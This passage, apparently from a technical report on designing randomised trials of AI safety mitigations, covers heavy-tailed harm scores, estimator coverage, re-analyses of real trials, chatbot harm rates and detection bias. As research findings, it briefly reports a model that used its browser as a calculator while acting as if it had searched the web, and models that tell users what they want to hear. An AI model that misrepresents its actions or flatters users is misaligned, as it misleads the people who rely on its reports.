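| 1.2 | Independent | 88.6%, 48.3% | 88.0%, 18.0% |
| 1.5 | Additive | 96.3%, 94.1% | 96.2%, 92.9% |
| 1.5 | Matched | 96.4%, 93.8% | 95.7%, 84.5% |
| 1.5 | Independent | 95.5%, 48.6% | 93.4%, 20.2% |
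| 1.8 | Additive | 95.7%, 93.2% | 95.6%, 93.0% |
| 1.8 | Matched | 95.9%, 93.8% | 95.6%, 89.5% |
| 1.8 | Independent | 96.9%, 49.1% | 96.9%, 69.1% |

A developer has only one population of users, and coverage in that population can be far below the average. With an index of 1.5, independent pairing and 20% treated, average coverage was 93%, but in one population the interval missed the true effect in about four out of five assignments.

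Of the three, independent pairing also most closely resembles a mitigation that prevents or causes extreme harm, because most people who would have an extreme outcome in one arm would have an ordinary one in the other.

### Outcomes that are mostly zero

In their 2013 statistics conference paper, *The Remarkable Robustness of Ordinary Least Squares in Randomized Clinical Trials*, Judkins and Porter simulated yes-or-no outcomes and outcomes that were usually zero but sometimes large. Non-zero amounts followed a gamma distribution, and the treatment changed both their frequency and their size. They drew 5,000 samples in each setting.

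For yes-or-no outcomes with a base rate of 0.5%, 2,000 people split equally between arms were enough for confidence intervals to reach about 95% coverage, even though such a trial has only about ten events if the treatment has no effect. This supports using event counts for rare harms.

The next table shows coverage when the treatment has a strong effect and 5% of untreated people have a non-zero outcome. The sizes of the non-zero outcomes follow an exponential distribution, which is the heaviest-tailed gamma distribution in the study's results.

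| People in the trial | Equal arms | 30% treated, ordinary standard error | 30% treated, robust standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 88.6% | 79.3% | 80.8% |
| 100 | 91.3% | 84.0% | 86.4% |
| 200 | 93.7% | 85.7% | 90.4% |
| 2,000 | 95.0% | 88.8% | 95.2% |

The "robust" standard error allows the arms to have different variances, but it doesn't limit the influence of extreme outcomes. When the arms differ in size, the ordinary standard error still gives poor coverage at 2,000 people because it weights the two arms' variances wrongly.

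The largest of these trials would have about as many non-zero outcomes as the running example, but a much thinner tail. An exponentially distributed amount is more than ten times its average about once in 22,000 events, compared with about once in 160 in the running example. Judkins and Porter also discarded trials in which everyone scored zero, which removed the cases where no sensible interval exists. With 50 people and a base rate of 0.5%, that was 77% of the trials with no treatment effect.

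### eBay's trials with identical arms

The eBay researchers Wang and Burke came closest to simulating harm scores, because their spending model has both a spike at zero and a one-sided power-law tail with an index between 1 and 2. They also ran 1,000 A/A trials, in which both arms get the same treatment, by sampling two million customers per arm from real spending data. Across these trials, the estimated percentage change in average spending had a standard deviation of 3.75 percentage points. A real change would have to be around 7.5% to stand out, which is larger than the effects in most of eBay's experiments.

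A/A trials are good at exposing false positives. When Wang and Burke fitted Huber's estimator separately to each arm, 93 of 500 trials were significant at the 10% level, compared with the 50 expected. Fitting both arms in one regression reduced this to 45.

But A/A trials can't show whether an estimator misses real effects. The true effect in these trials is zero, so an estimator that always returned zero would have no error. The transformed difference-in-means would also have little error on harm scores, because its estimate is close to zero whatever the mitigation does to the rare harms.

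Wang and Burke also simulated real increases in spending. With a sample size of 10 million and a true increase of 2.2%, the winsorised estimate was too low by 0.70 percentage points on average, and the Huber estimate by 0.29. (Their table labels these figures as mean absolute deviations, but many are negative, so they appear to be average errors.)

Winsorising's reported advantage in mean squared error looks too large. For this setting, Wang and Burke give 0.0000008 for winsorising and 0.0015 for the ordinary estimate, a ratio of about 1,900. But winsorising's average error of 0.0070 implies a mean squared error of at least 0.000049, so the reported figure seems to leave out the bias. Including it reduces the advantage to about 30-fold.

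### Features that no study combined

| Simulations | Mostly zeros | One-sided power-law tail | Treatment changes event frequency | Covariate-adaptive assignment | Unequal arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes, four strata | Yes |
| Athey and colleagues | No | No, but real data skewed | No | No | Yes, in medical data |
| Chen and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |
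| Judkins and Porter | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Wang and Burke | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

In Wang and Burke's model, the treatment changes how much buyers spend but not how many people buy. The mitigation in the running example changes how often harm occurs but not how severe it is.

Only Li and colleagues tested covariate-adaptive assignment, and their trials were too small to study rare harms. A trial of 1,000 people with the running example's event rates would have a 93% chance of producing no events.

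### The missing simulation

A simulation for harm trials could start from the running example and vary these features:

| Feature | Settings |
|---|---|
| Trial size | 2 million and 8 million users |
| Control events | 100 per million users, 80% of them in the high-risk 5% |
| Severity | Power law with index 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 or 2.5, capped at 1,000 or 1,000,000 |
| Effect of the mitigation | None; prevents half of events at random; prevents the milder half; halves severity; Version B |
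| Strata | 2, 20 and 200 |
| Assignment | Coin tosses, permuted blocks, biased coins and minimisation |
| Share of users with the mitigation | 50%, 20% and 5% |
| Estimators | Difference in means, plain and stratified; transformed difference-in-means, plain and stratified; winsorised mean with a fixed cut-off; event count |

For every estimator, the simulation should measure coverage of the mean harm effect, both among enrolled users and in the wider pool. It should report coverage of the estimator's own target, such as the change in capped harm, in a separate column so that readers don't mistake a valid interval for capped harm for a valid interval for total harm. It should also report interval width, how often the estimate has the wrong sign, and how coverage differs between trials with and without an extreme event.

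Some software will fail when nearly all scores are zero. The researchers should decide in advance how to count those failures, because dropping them would make the method look better than it is. With 10,000 repetitions, the standard error of a coverage estimate of 95% would be about 0.2 percentage points.

Most of the simulations need little compute. For the difference in means, the program only needs to draw the roughly 150 events in each trial, with their severities and arms, because everyone else scores zero. Minimisation takes longer because the program must assign all two million users in order. But those assignments don't depend on harm, so it can generate a few hundred sequences and reuse each with many sets of events.

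The earlier calculations provide a check on the code. With two equal arms, the Wald interval should have coverage near 95% in the main version and about 41% in Version B for the effect in the wider pool. The simulation would be most informative where there are no theoretical results, especially for minimisation when a few users dominate and for the transformed estimator with 200 strata and almost no events.

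## Re-analyses of real trials with heavy-tailed outcomes

In re-analyses of real trials, ordinary and robust estimates from the same data sometimes differed by a factor of 20 or more. This disagreement doesn't show which estimate is right, because nobody knows the true effect. In three trials, researchers tested the ordinary confidence interval by filling in the missing potential outcomes. Its coverage stayed close to 95%, even in a trial where one person accounted for a third of the variation.

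### An HIV trial with two very different answers

Li and colleagues tried their transformed difference-in-means on AIDS Clinical Trial Group Study 193A, which randomised patients with advanced HIV disease to four drug regimens. The outcome is a patient's count of CD4 cells, which are immune cells that HIV destroys, so a higher count is better. One comparison is between triple therapy and a therapy that alternated monthly between two drugs. The results at week 8 were:

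| Estimator | Estimated gain from triple therapy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 14,265 | 6,546 to 21,984 |
| Transformed difference-in-means | 673 | 217 to 1,129 |

Both estimates favour triple therapy, but the first is 21 times the second and their intervals don't overlap. Under the shift assumption, both estimators would have the same target. The estimates differ by about 3.5 standard errors, using the normal approximation, so the estimators are almost certainly not measuring one common shift.

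One outlier couldn't have caused this. The difference in means is 3.6 times its standard error, whereas a single dominant patient would make that ratio about 1. A ratio of 3.6 would take about 13 equally extreme patients, all on triple therapy. More likely, triple therapy raised high counts much more than typical ones.

The re-analysis is a weak test of covariate-adaptive assignment because Li and colleagues formed the strata afterwards, for their analysis. Stratifying this way by baseline characteristics is legitimate, but it doesn't show how the estimator performs when software has used the strata to balance the arms.

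Missing data is another problem. According to *cd4*, the documentation for one copy of the public data, patients skipped visits, came at the wrong times or dropped out. Patients had between one and nine measurements in the first 40 weeks. A comparison at week 8 therefore includes only patients measured around then, and the therapy may have affected who stayed in the trial.

### Were the cell counts converted correctly?

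The estimates are also far too large to be CD4 counts in the usual unit, cells per cubic millimetre. The trial enrolled only patients with counts of at most 50, and a healthy adult usually has about 500 to 1,500. An average gain of 14,265 in eight weeks is impossible, and even 673 is hard to believe. Yet Li and colleagues plot the counts in units of 100,000.

The public file contains log(CD4 + 1) instead of the count. Neither *cd4* nor *cd4* (2021), which documents a copy in a software package from the drug company Merck, gives the base of the logarithm. An analyst who wants counts has to reverse the logarithm, and the result depends heavily on the base:

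| Value in the file | CD4 count with base e | CD4 count with base 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 11 | 315 |
| 3.0 | 19 | 999 |
| 3.5 | 32 | 3,161 |
| 5.0 | 147 | 99,999 |
| 6.0 | 402 | 999,999 |

Base e is almost certainly correct. The first documentation includes code for a plot of typical values over time, with an axis from 2.5 to 3.5. That range is 11 to 32 cells in base e, which fits the entry limit of 50, but 315 to 3,161 cells in base 10. Using base 10 would also turn real counts of 150 to 400 cells into hundreds of thousands, like the counts in Li and colleagues' plot.

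Using the wrong base would raise CD4 + 1 to the power 2.3, because 10^(ln x) = x^(ln 10). A patient with 200 cells would then have a converted count about 180 times that of a patient with 20, instead of about 10 times. If the true counts had a power-law tail with an index of 4, their variance would be finite, but the converted counts would have an index of 1.7 and an infinite variance. The conversion could therefore have created much of the heavy tail that the method is supposed to handle.

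It could also have widened the gap between the two estimates. Suppose triple therapy raised everyone's CD4 + 1 by 25%. A patient with 19 cells would gain 5, and one with 147 would gain 37, about 7 times as many. After conversion with base 10, those gains would become about 670 and 67,000, so the second would seem 100 times as large as the first. This would make the shift assumption look much worse than it is.

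The wrong base is inferred from the published numbers and the documentation, and at least one other explanation is possible. If Li and colleagues expressed the counts per millilitre, every figure would be 1,000 times as large. The two estimates would then be gains of 14.3 and 0.67 cells per cubic millimetre, which are both possible, and the 21-fold disagreement would be real. The wrong base seems somewhat more likely, because the documentation gives no reason to convert to millilitres and an unlabelled logarithm is easy to misread.

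This is quick to check with another copy of the data, documented in R Project's *CD4 Cells Count Data in Aids Randomized Controlled Clinical Trial*, which contains CD4 + 1 without the logarithm. If the average counts at week 8 differ by about 14 cells in that copy, the explanation is probably the units. Comparing the logarithms directly would also avoid the question, since the base would then only rescale the estimate and its interval. But the target would then be a ratio of typical counts instead of a difference in average counts.

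### One person's medical bills

The RAND Health Insurance Experiment randomly assigned people to free medical care or to plans in which they paid part of the cost. Chen and colleagues re-analysed the second-year spending of 5,477 participants, 1,843 of whom had free care. People with free care spent on average about $156 (34%) more. After subtracting each arm's average, one person accounted for about a third of the remaining variation in spending.

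The worst-affected user in the running example typically has a similar share, so RAND is a useful test of whether the ordinary Wald interval works when outcomes are this concentrated.

Coverage can't be measured in a real trial without further assumptions, because each person has only one observed outcome. Chen and colleagues filled in the other outcome using two models. The constant model assumed that free care raised everyone's spending by the same number of dollars, and the proportional model assumed that it multiplied everyone's spending by the same factor. The true average effect was then known under each model, so they randomised the same people 100,000 times and counted how often the interval contained it.

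They did the same with two other experiments. The Oregon Health Insurance Experiment used a lottery to give people the chance to get public health insurance, and the outcome was emergency-department charges. The Hillstrom experiment randomly assigned a retailer's customers to get a marketing email or no email, and the outcome was spending over the next two weeks.

| Experiment | People | Assumed effect | Largest person's share of variation | Coverage, equal arms | Coverage, 20% treated |
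|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 5,477 | Constant | 33% | 95.4% | 93.7% |
| RAND | 5,477 | Proportional | 37% | 95.5% | 92.6% |
| Oregon | 19,619 | Constant | 1.6% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Oregon | 19,619 | Proportional | 1.6% | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Hillstrom | 42,613 | Constant | 2.6% | 95.1% | 94.5% |
| Hillstrom | 42,613 | Proportional | 5.8% | 96.1% | 94.4% |

With equal arms, coverage was at least 95% in every case, far above the worst-case floors of 42% and 84%. Coverage fell most in RAND with 20% treated, where the interval missed the true effect 7.4% of the time instead of 5%. In the real trial, 34% of participants had free care, so its coverage was probably between the last two columns.

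Adjusting for spending in the previous year made almost no difference. In RAND, it changed coverage by at most 0.1 percentage points. Previous spending did little to explain the largest bill. Chen and colleagues had to use the logarithm of previous spending because one person's raw figure was so extreme that it would have distorted the adjustment.

These results are reassuring for a mitigation that leaves extreme harms unchanged or makes them all milder by the same factor, but much less so for one that prevents or causes individual disasters. In both models, a person with an enormous bill under one plan would also have a very large bill under the other. Neither model includes anyone whose bill is enormous only with free care, a pairing that can make confidence-interval coverage fall sharply. Chen and colleagues redrew assignments by complete randomisation, so they did not test stratified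 blocks or minimisation.

### Deleting one observation

A simpler way to look for fragile results is to delete one observation and rerun the analysis. *Channeling Fisher* (Young, 2019), which Chen and colleagues cite, examined published experiments and found that about a third of the results significant at the 1% level could lose their significance if a single observation was deleted.

The figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the analyst deliberately removes the most influential observation, and a small change is enough to make a barely significant result non-significant. Deletion is most useful for comparing how much different outcomes depend on one case. A typical trial in the running example gives an estimate of −135 points per million users, with an interval from −260 to −10. The worst event in its control arm might have a severity of about 25. Without that event, the estimate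 is −110 and the interval runs from about −225 to +5, so the result is no longer significant. The comparison of event counts hardly changes, with z falling from 4.1 to 4.0.

The estimate after deletion should not be treated as a correction, because the deleted event may be a harm that the mitigation caused. Suppose a Version B trial contains one such event, of severity 1,000. The full data give an estimate of +865 and an interval that includes zero. If the analyst deletes that event, which is the only sign that the mitigation could cause extreme harm, the estimate becomes −135 and the mitigation appears to have a statistically significant benefit.

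### An email that doubled the number of buyers

The Hillstrom data show how robust estimators can behave when nearly all outcomes are zero. In *Bayesian X-Learner*, Uehara analysed data on 42,613 customers. About half received an email advertising men's merchandise, and the rest received no email. Only 389 customers (0.9%) bought anything in the following two weeks.

| Method | Estimated effect per customer | 95% interval |
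|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | $0.770 | $0.485 to $1.054 |
| Huber-based estimator | $0.020 | $0.007 to $0.046 |
| Bayesian X-Learner, default setting | −$0.003 | −$0.029 to $0.020 |
| Bayesian X-Learner, most robust setting | $0.000 | −$0.009 to $0.009 |

Uehara's own method, Bayesian X-Learner, gives almost no weight to very large deviations. Uehara argues that a few big spenders produce the $0.77 estimate and calls the near-zero estimates "the most honest reading" of the data, but accepts that nobody can say which estimate is correct without knowing the true effect.

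However, other figures from the same experiment suggest that the email worked mainly by doubling the number of buyers, not by attracting a few huge orders. About 1.2% of customers who got the email bought something (roughly 260 people), compared with 0.6% of those who didn't (roughly 130), a difference of about six standard errors. Average spending per customer was about $1.42 with the email and $0.65 without it, so the average buyer spent roughly the same amount in both arms, a little over $100.

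Chen and colleagues' results also count against the outlier explanation. Assuming a constant effect, the most extreme customer accounts for only 2.6% of the variation, and the ordinary interval has 95.1% coverage. There is therefore good reason to trust the $0.77 estimate for average spending and its interval. The robust estimates are close to zero because more than 98% of customers would have bought nothing with or without the email.

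If the retailer were deciding whether to email a million customers, the estimate of $0.77 per customer would imply $770,000 of extra sales. The Huber-based estimate would imply only $20,000, but it does not estimate total sales.

The email is nearly a mirror image of the mitigation in the running example, so the same robust methods could make that mitigation look useless even if it had prevented half of all harm.

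But customers' spending may have a lighter tail than harm does. Uehara estimates a tail index of 2.0 to 2.5 from the 40 to 100 largest purchases. With 70 purchases, an index of 2.25 has a standard error of about 0.27, so the data are compatible with either a finite or an infinite variance. Uehara gets about 1.4 when including more purchases, and interprets this as a heavier tail further out. But the added purchases are smaller, so the lower estimate is weak evidence about the extremes.

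### When the units change the answer

Some robust estimates also depend on the outcome's units. Uehara re-analysed a job-training trial with 445 participants, whose outcome was earnings in 1978. The standard estimate is a gain of about $1,700. Bayesian X-Learner estimated the effect as −$0.60 with its default setting and about $16 with its most robust setting.

This happened because the method's thresholds are set for outcomes with a spread of about 1. Earnings vary by thousands of dollars, so the method treated ordinary differences between people as outliers. After Uehara divided earnings by a robust measure of their spread, the two settings gave estimates of $253 and $1,745. The second is close to the standard estimate, but its interval runs from −$1 to $3,177.

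The problem was obvious here because there was a standard estimate to compare with. A developer testing a new mitigation would not have one, and the software leaves the rescaling off by default. Uehara's rescaling would also fail for harm scores, because it divides by their median absolute deviation, which is zero.

### Why small effects need a million customers

The Hillstrom email roughly doubled average spending, an unusually large effect. *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) considers a more typical case. In its hypothetical experiment, as Athey and colleagues describe it, the average customer spends $7, with a standard deviation of $75. An advert that raised the average by $0.35 would be highly profitable.

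For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the 5% level with equal arms, the total number of customers needed is approximately

n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / effect)².

With a standard deviation of $75 and an effect of $0.35, this gives about 1.4 million. The number is large because the effect is only 0.0047 standard deviations, and halving the effect would quadruple the number.

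The same formula explains why the difference in means worked for Hillstrom. Its interval implies a standard deviation of about $15, so an effect of $0.77 is 0.05 standard deviations, and about 12,000 customers would have been enough to detect it. In the running example, the effect is only about 0.0015 standard deviations, a third of Lewis and Rao's figure, so the trial needs 13.5 million users.

A developer who estimated the standard deviation from a small pilot with no extreme events would underestimate it and plan too small a trial. If the pilot resembled a typical trial in the running example, with a standard error of 64 points instead of 136, the formula would give about 3 million users instead of 13.5 million.

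### Real outcomes with a known effect

A re-analysis can show that two estimators give different results, but not how far either result is from the true effect. Sometimes it can also show why the results differ. For Hillstrom, the number of buyers explains the difference.

To measure that, a developer could adapt Athey and colleagues' test with medical bills, using records from users who never had the mitigation. The developer would randomly divide these users into two arms, then delete a random half of the harmful events in one arm to imitate a mitigation that prevents half of them. Repeating this many times would show how often each estimator's interval contains the known effect.

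The developer could imitate Version B by also adding a few events of severity 1,000 to the same arm. The developer would have to assume their number and severity, since records of the old system can't show what a new mitigation might cause. The test would still show whether an estimator can detect such events when they occur.

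## Deployed AI systems: what is known about harm distributions and mitigation trials

Developers have published how often warning signs of severe harm appear, but apparently not how the severity of actual harm is distributed. A heavy-tailed distribution of harm is therefore still an assumption for AI systems, though a plausible one. No published trial seems to have randomised live users to use a system with or without a safeguard, or used a severity-weighted harm score as its outcome. The closest trials measured questionnaire answers, toxic comments or performance on a task.

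### How common the warning signs are

OpenAI's October 2025 figures for ChatGPT count both users and messages. *Who's in Charge?* graded 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models on a scale from none to severe. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) estimates how often the model's outputs would break policy on ordinary traffic, before any other safeguards apply.

| Sign or behaviour | Rate per million | Unit | Source |
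|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 700 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 100 | Messages | OpenAI |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 1,500 | Weekly users | OpenAI |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 300 | Messages | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality | 760 | Conversations | *Who's in Charge?* |
| Signs that the user adopted a distorted belief | 480 | Conversations | *Who's in Charge?* |
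| Signs that the user acted against their own values | 180 | Conversations | *Who's in Charge?* |
| Output that breaks the harassment policy | 466 | Model outputs | OpenAI |

The rates of 480 and 180 come closest to measuring actual harm. But the researchers could count a case only if it showed in the conversation, for example when a user came back and regretted sending a message that Claude had drafted. People who never came back are missing, so *Who's in Charge?* treats these rates as lower bounds. Both are above the 100 events per million users in the running example, which suggests that 100 is low for mild harms, though it may still be too high for severe ones.

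A trial needs rates per user, which are hard to derive from rates per conversation. Suppose each user has 50 conversations during the trial. If the 480 affected conversations per million are spread randomly across users, about 2.4% of users have at least one. If all 50 of each affected user's conversations are affected, the figure is 0.048%. The rate per user could therefore vary about 50-fold, depending on how concentrated the affected conversations are among users.

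### Concentrated use, unknown severity

The best evidence of concentration is about emotional conversations. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers on the conversations of about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode to detect cues such as seeking support or expressing affection. For most cues, most of these users rarely or never showed the cue, but the top tenth showed it regularly, and a few showed it in over half of their conversations.

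These cues aren't harms. A share of conversations also can't have a heavy tail, because it can't exceed 100%. Total harm per user could have a heavy tail if the most affected people also use the chatbot far more than everyone else.

Usage figures don't settle that. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The 981 who finished the study averaged 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7, about five times as much. If usage followed a power law with a tail index of 1.5, the heaviest of 981 users would typically average around 40 times the mean. But the instructions probably evened out usage, so ordinary customers may differ much more in how much they use it.

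Public data can make it hard to tell how much use comes from each person. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) cites research showing that power users dominate WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, more than they dominate a random sample of Microsoft's Bing Copilot logs. WildChat required no login, so researchers have to link conversations by IP address, which *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) calls far less reliable than Copilot's account logins and cookies. One of that paper's cleaning steps removed 3,099 addresses with 677,000 conversations, or about 218 each. A single address could represent one very heavy user, a whole office or an automated script.

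The evidence on severity is even weaker. The four-level scale in *Who's in Charge?* and the incident grades that Giudici and colleagues analysed rank harms but don't measure how much worse one is than another, which a tail index requires. Incident databases also lack a matching count of users, and serious cases are more likely to be reported. The tail index of 1.5 in the running example is therefore an assumption used as a stress test rather than a measured value.

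The evidence on which conversations carry risk is firmer. *Who's in Charge?* reports that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with under 1% for software development, which accounts for about 40% of use. Past topics would therefore be a sensible basis for strata. But an eight-fold difference is much smaller than the 76-fold difference in the running example, so a developer would also need other information, such as earlier incidents.

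### Randomised trials of chatbots

Fang and colleagues randomly assigned individual participants to one of nine conditions for 28 days, combining three versions of ChatGPT (text, a neutral voice and a more engaging voice) with three kinds of daily conversation. The outcomes were questionnaire scores for loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. After adjustment for time spent with the chatbot, participants using either voice version scored slightly better than those using text on loneliness, dependence and problematic use. The differences in loneliness were 0.03 to 0.04 points on a four-point scale.

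Adjusting for usage time is a weakness, because the assigned version affected how long people used it. Text users averaged 4.4 minutes a day and engaging-voice users 6.2. If a voice harms people by keeping them talking longer, the adjustment removes part of that harm from the estimate. A developer deciding on release would want the unadjusted difference.

The trial is also uninformative about rare harm, because at the running example's control rate we would expect about 0.1 events among 981 people. Questionnaire scores are bounded, so one person can't dominate the result, and ordinary standard errors should work well.

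*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports longitudinal randomised trials with 3,532 people on the psychological effects of AI that seeks a relationship with its user. The trials used steering vectors, which adjust a model's internal activity. As the title indicates, the effects depended on dose and exposure. This design could help test mitigations that can be applied at different strengths, but the sample is again far too small to study harms that affect one person in 10,000.

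*Taming Toxic Talk*, a 2026 field trial, looked at behaviour that a platform had already recorded. Researchers contacted people whose comments online communities had removed for toxicity. They individually assigned those who agreed to take part to a control group or to one of five chatbots that tried to talk with them about their behaviour. The chatbots had no significant effect on outcomes including later toxicity, removed comments and suspensions. Recruiting people with a history of the outcome is a good way to get more events. But only 12% of those contacted responded, and the conversations went worse with people who had been more hostile before, so the people who mattered most may have been the hardest to help.

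Human-uplift trials test whether access to AI makes people better at a task, including tasks that stand in for serious misuse. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 experts about 16 such studies, 15 of them randomised. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110, and only three had more than 1,000. Seven were about worst-case misuse.

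These trials measure task performance, often by students or professionals standing in for attackers. Average uplift could be close to zero even if AI greatly helped a few unusually capable people. Paskov and colleagues argue that extrapolating from people who are easy to recruit is risky because policy decisions often depend on rare or adversarial behaviour.

### The comparisons developers publish more often

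Developers usually compare a system before and after an update, or test two versions offline. OpenAI did both for its October 2025 update. The table shows how much undesired responses fell, as measured by each method. The figures for the automated tests are calculated from the published pass rates, which rose from 27% to 92% for mental health, for example.

| Area | Real traffic, before and after | Automated test on hard cases | Clinicians' ratings, compared with the older GPT-4o |
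|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 65% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 94% | 42% |

All three methods showed an improvement, but they measured what the model wrote, not what happened to users. The clinicians also agreed only 71% to 77% of the time. For self-harm, OpenAI introduced other safeguards alongside the new model, so the 65% fall isn't the effect of the model alone.

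Before-and-after comparisons also pick up changes in who uses the system and why. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The median variation within one model's time in service was larger than the median change between successive models. Changes between models were larger only above the 75th percentile. Updates to the models' instructions may explain some of the variation within a release, but these would also confound a before-and-after comparison. A randomised trial avoids this problem by running both arms over the same period.

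Offline tests avoid drift, but the result depends on the test. Anthropic gave its models real conversations that had already gone wrong and checked whether the models could change course. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 91% of conversations involving self-harm or mental health struggles, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. In a similar test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), Opus 4.5 changed course in only 10% of conversations, compared with 37% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. To combine these results into one safety number, a developer would have to decide how much each failure matters, as with a harm score.

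Williams and colleagues tried to make offline tests more realistic. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. Among behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. Its worst error for GPT-5.4 involved the model using its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the observed rate was 35.2.

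Unlike a trial, replaying conversations lets the developer see how both systems respond to the same message. To detect a mitigation like Version B, the developer could search for conversations in which the old reply was safe and the new one was dangerous.

But a replay shows only how the chatbot replies. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) went slightly further and found that replacing a concerning chatbot message with a safer one made the chatbot's next reply less concerning too. That is causal evidence about the chatbot, but not about harm to a person. Like trials, replays tend to miss very rare failures, so Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and using weights to correct for the oversampling.

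### Linked accounts and shared harm

The running example assumes that one user's assignment doesn't affect another user's harm. This fails if one person has an account in each arm. Suppose 200 events are expected among two million accounts under the old system, and 20 of them involve such people, split evenly between their two accounts. Suppose also that the mitigation prevents half of the events on the accounts that have it.

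If those people switch to their other account, the prevented events happen in the control arm instead. The control arm then has 105 events per million accounts and the mitigation arm has 50, so the estimated fall is 55 instead of the true 50. If the mitigation gets people help that protects them on both accounts, the control arm has 95 events and the estimated fall is 45. A larger trial won't remove the bias in either case.

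The remedy is to link accounts that probably belong to the same person and assign them together. Randomising conversations would be even worse, because everyone could then get both versions. It would also make it impossible to test mitigations that carry information between conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes one such mitigation, in which short safety notes carry information about serious risk from one conversation to the next. In tests where risk built up over several conversations, the notes and related training improved safe responses by 39% for self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

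One user can also harm many people. Suppose someone in the mitigation arm causes harm of severity 20 to each of 50 others. If the analyst sums these harms in that user's score, they count as one event of severity 1,000, which adds about 1,000 points per million to both the estimate and the standard error. If the analyst instead counts 50 independent events, the estimate still rises by 1,000, but the events contribute only √(50 × 20²) ≈ 141 to the standard error, so one person's actions would look like a result of about seven standard errors.

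Counting harm by the victim's arm causes a different error. If a mitigation stops users from defrauding other users, potential victims in both arms benefit equally, and the estimated effect is close to zero.

If people in the same organisation share accounts, advice or risks, the developer can assign whole organisations to trial arms. This reduces precision because risk differs between organisations. If the average organisation has k events and the standard deviation of expected events across organisations is 2k, the variance of an organisation's count is roughly k + (2k)².

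| Users per organisation | Expected events | Increase in standard error, event count | Increase in standard error, mean harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 18% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 124% | 13% |

These figures use control-arm rates and assume that severity is unrelated to the organisation. The estimate of the mean harm effect loses less precision because random differences in severity already account for most of its variance.

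*Robust Design-Based Estimation and Inference for Stratified Randomized Trials* (Wang and Hansen, 2024) shows that the usual stratified estimators can converge on the wrong value when strata are small and organisation size is related to the effect. For example, a trial might have many pairs, each with one organisation of 10,000 users and one of 1,000. Without the mitigation, both organisations have 200 events per million. The mitigation halves the rate in the large organisation and has no effect in the small one, so the average effect per user is −91 events per million.

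Within a pair, the estimated effect is −100 if the large organisation gets the mitigation and 0 if the small one does. Averaging over pairs therefore gives −50, however many pairs there are. Wang and Hansen recommend the Hájek estimator, which divides total events by total users in each arm, weighting for any differences in assignment probability. In this example it converges to −91.

Their theory also rules out dominance by a few large clusters. A large customer can dominate a trial even if no individual user does. A common measure of dominance is the effective number of clusters, (sum of sizes)² / (sum of squared sizes). If one organisation has a million users and 1,000 others have 1,000 each, the trial has two million users but an effective number of about four clusters.

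### When detection differs between the arms

The number of harms recorded depends on the detector. In *ShareChat* (2025), a collection of conversations from five chatbot platforms, the share of conversations containing a toxic reply ranged from 3.0% to 5.8% across detection methods. In a trial, detection errors that affect both arms equally mostly make the effect look smaller, but errors that differ between the arms can make a mitigation appear to have an effect when it has none.

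Suppose both arms have 100 true events per million, but the detector finds 80% of them in the control arm and only 40% in the mitigation arm. The mitigation then seems to halve harm. This could easily happen if the mitigation ends conversations early, because the harm would occur after the transcript stops. A mitigation that encourages people to talk about their distress could instead raise detection from 60% to 90%. If it cut true events from 100 to 50 per million, the recorded counts would be 60 and 45, a fall of 25% instead of 50%.

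Classifiers applied to the chatbot's replies are especially risky as outcome measures, because the mitigation changes those replies directly. Phang and colleagues warn that a model's personality can affect such scores regardless of what the user does. User approval is no better as an outcome measure. *Who's in Charge?* found that people gave more thumbs-up ratings to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them.

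Users often can't be blinded to how a chatbot behaves, but Paskov and colleagues report that researchers can still blind the people who assess outcomes. In a harm trial, reviewers would judge cases without knowing the trial arm, and the developer would hide from them any standard message that reveals it. Reports from users or their families can help find harm that doesn't appear in the transcript.

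Blinding can't recover events that nobody flagged, so reviewers also need to check some unflagged users in both arms to find out whether detection differs. Suppose the detector misses 40 events per million users, all among the 10,000 users with the highest scores below its threshold. Checking 10,000 of the million users at random would find almost nothing. Checking a random 1,000 of the 10,000 high-scoring users should find four events, each counted as 10 because reviewers checked one in ten of those users. The resulting estimate of 40 has a standard error of about 20, compared with about 6 if reviewers check all 10,000.

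### Harm that appears later

In a short trial, delayed harm can look like prevented harm. If a mitigation only postpones half of all events by two months, it appears to halve harm in a one-month trial. A short trial can also miss damage that builds up slowly, such as dependence on a chatbot.

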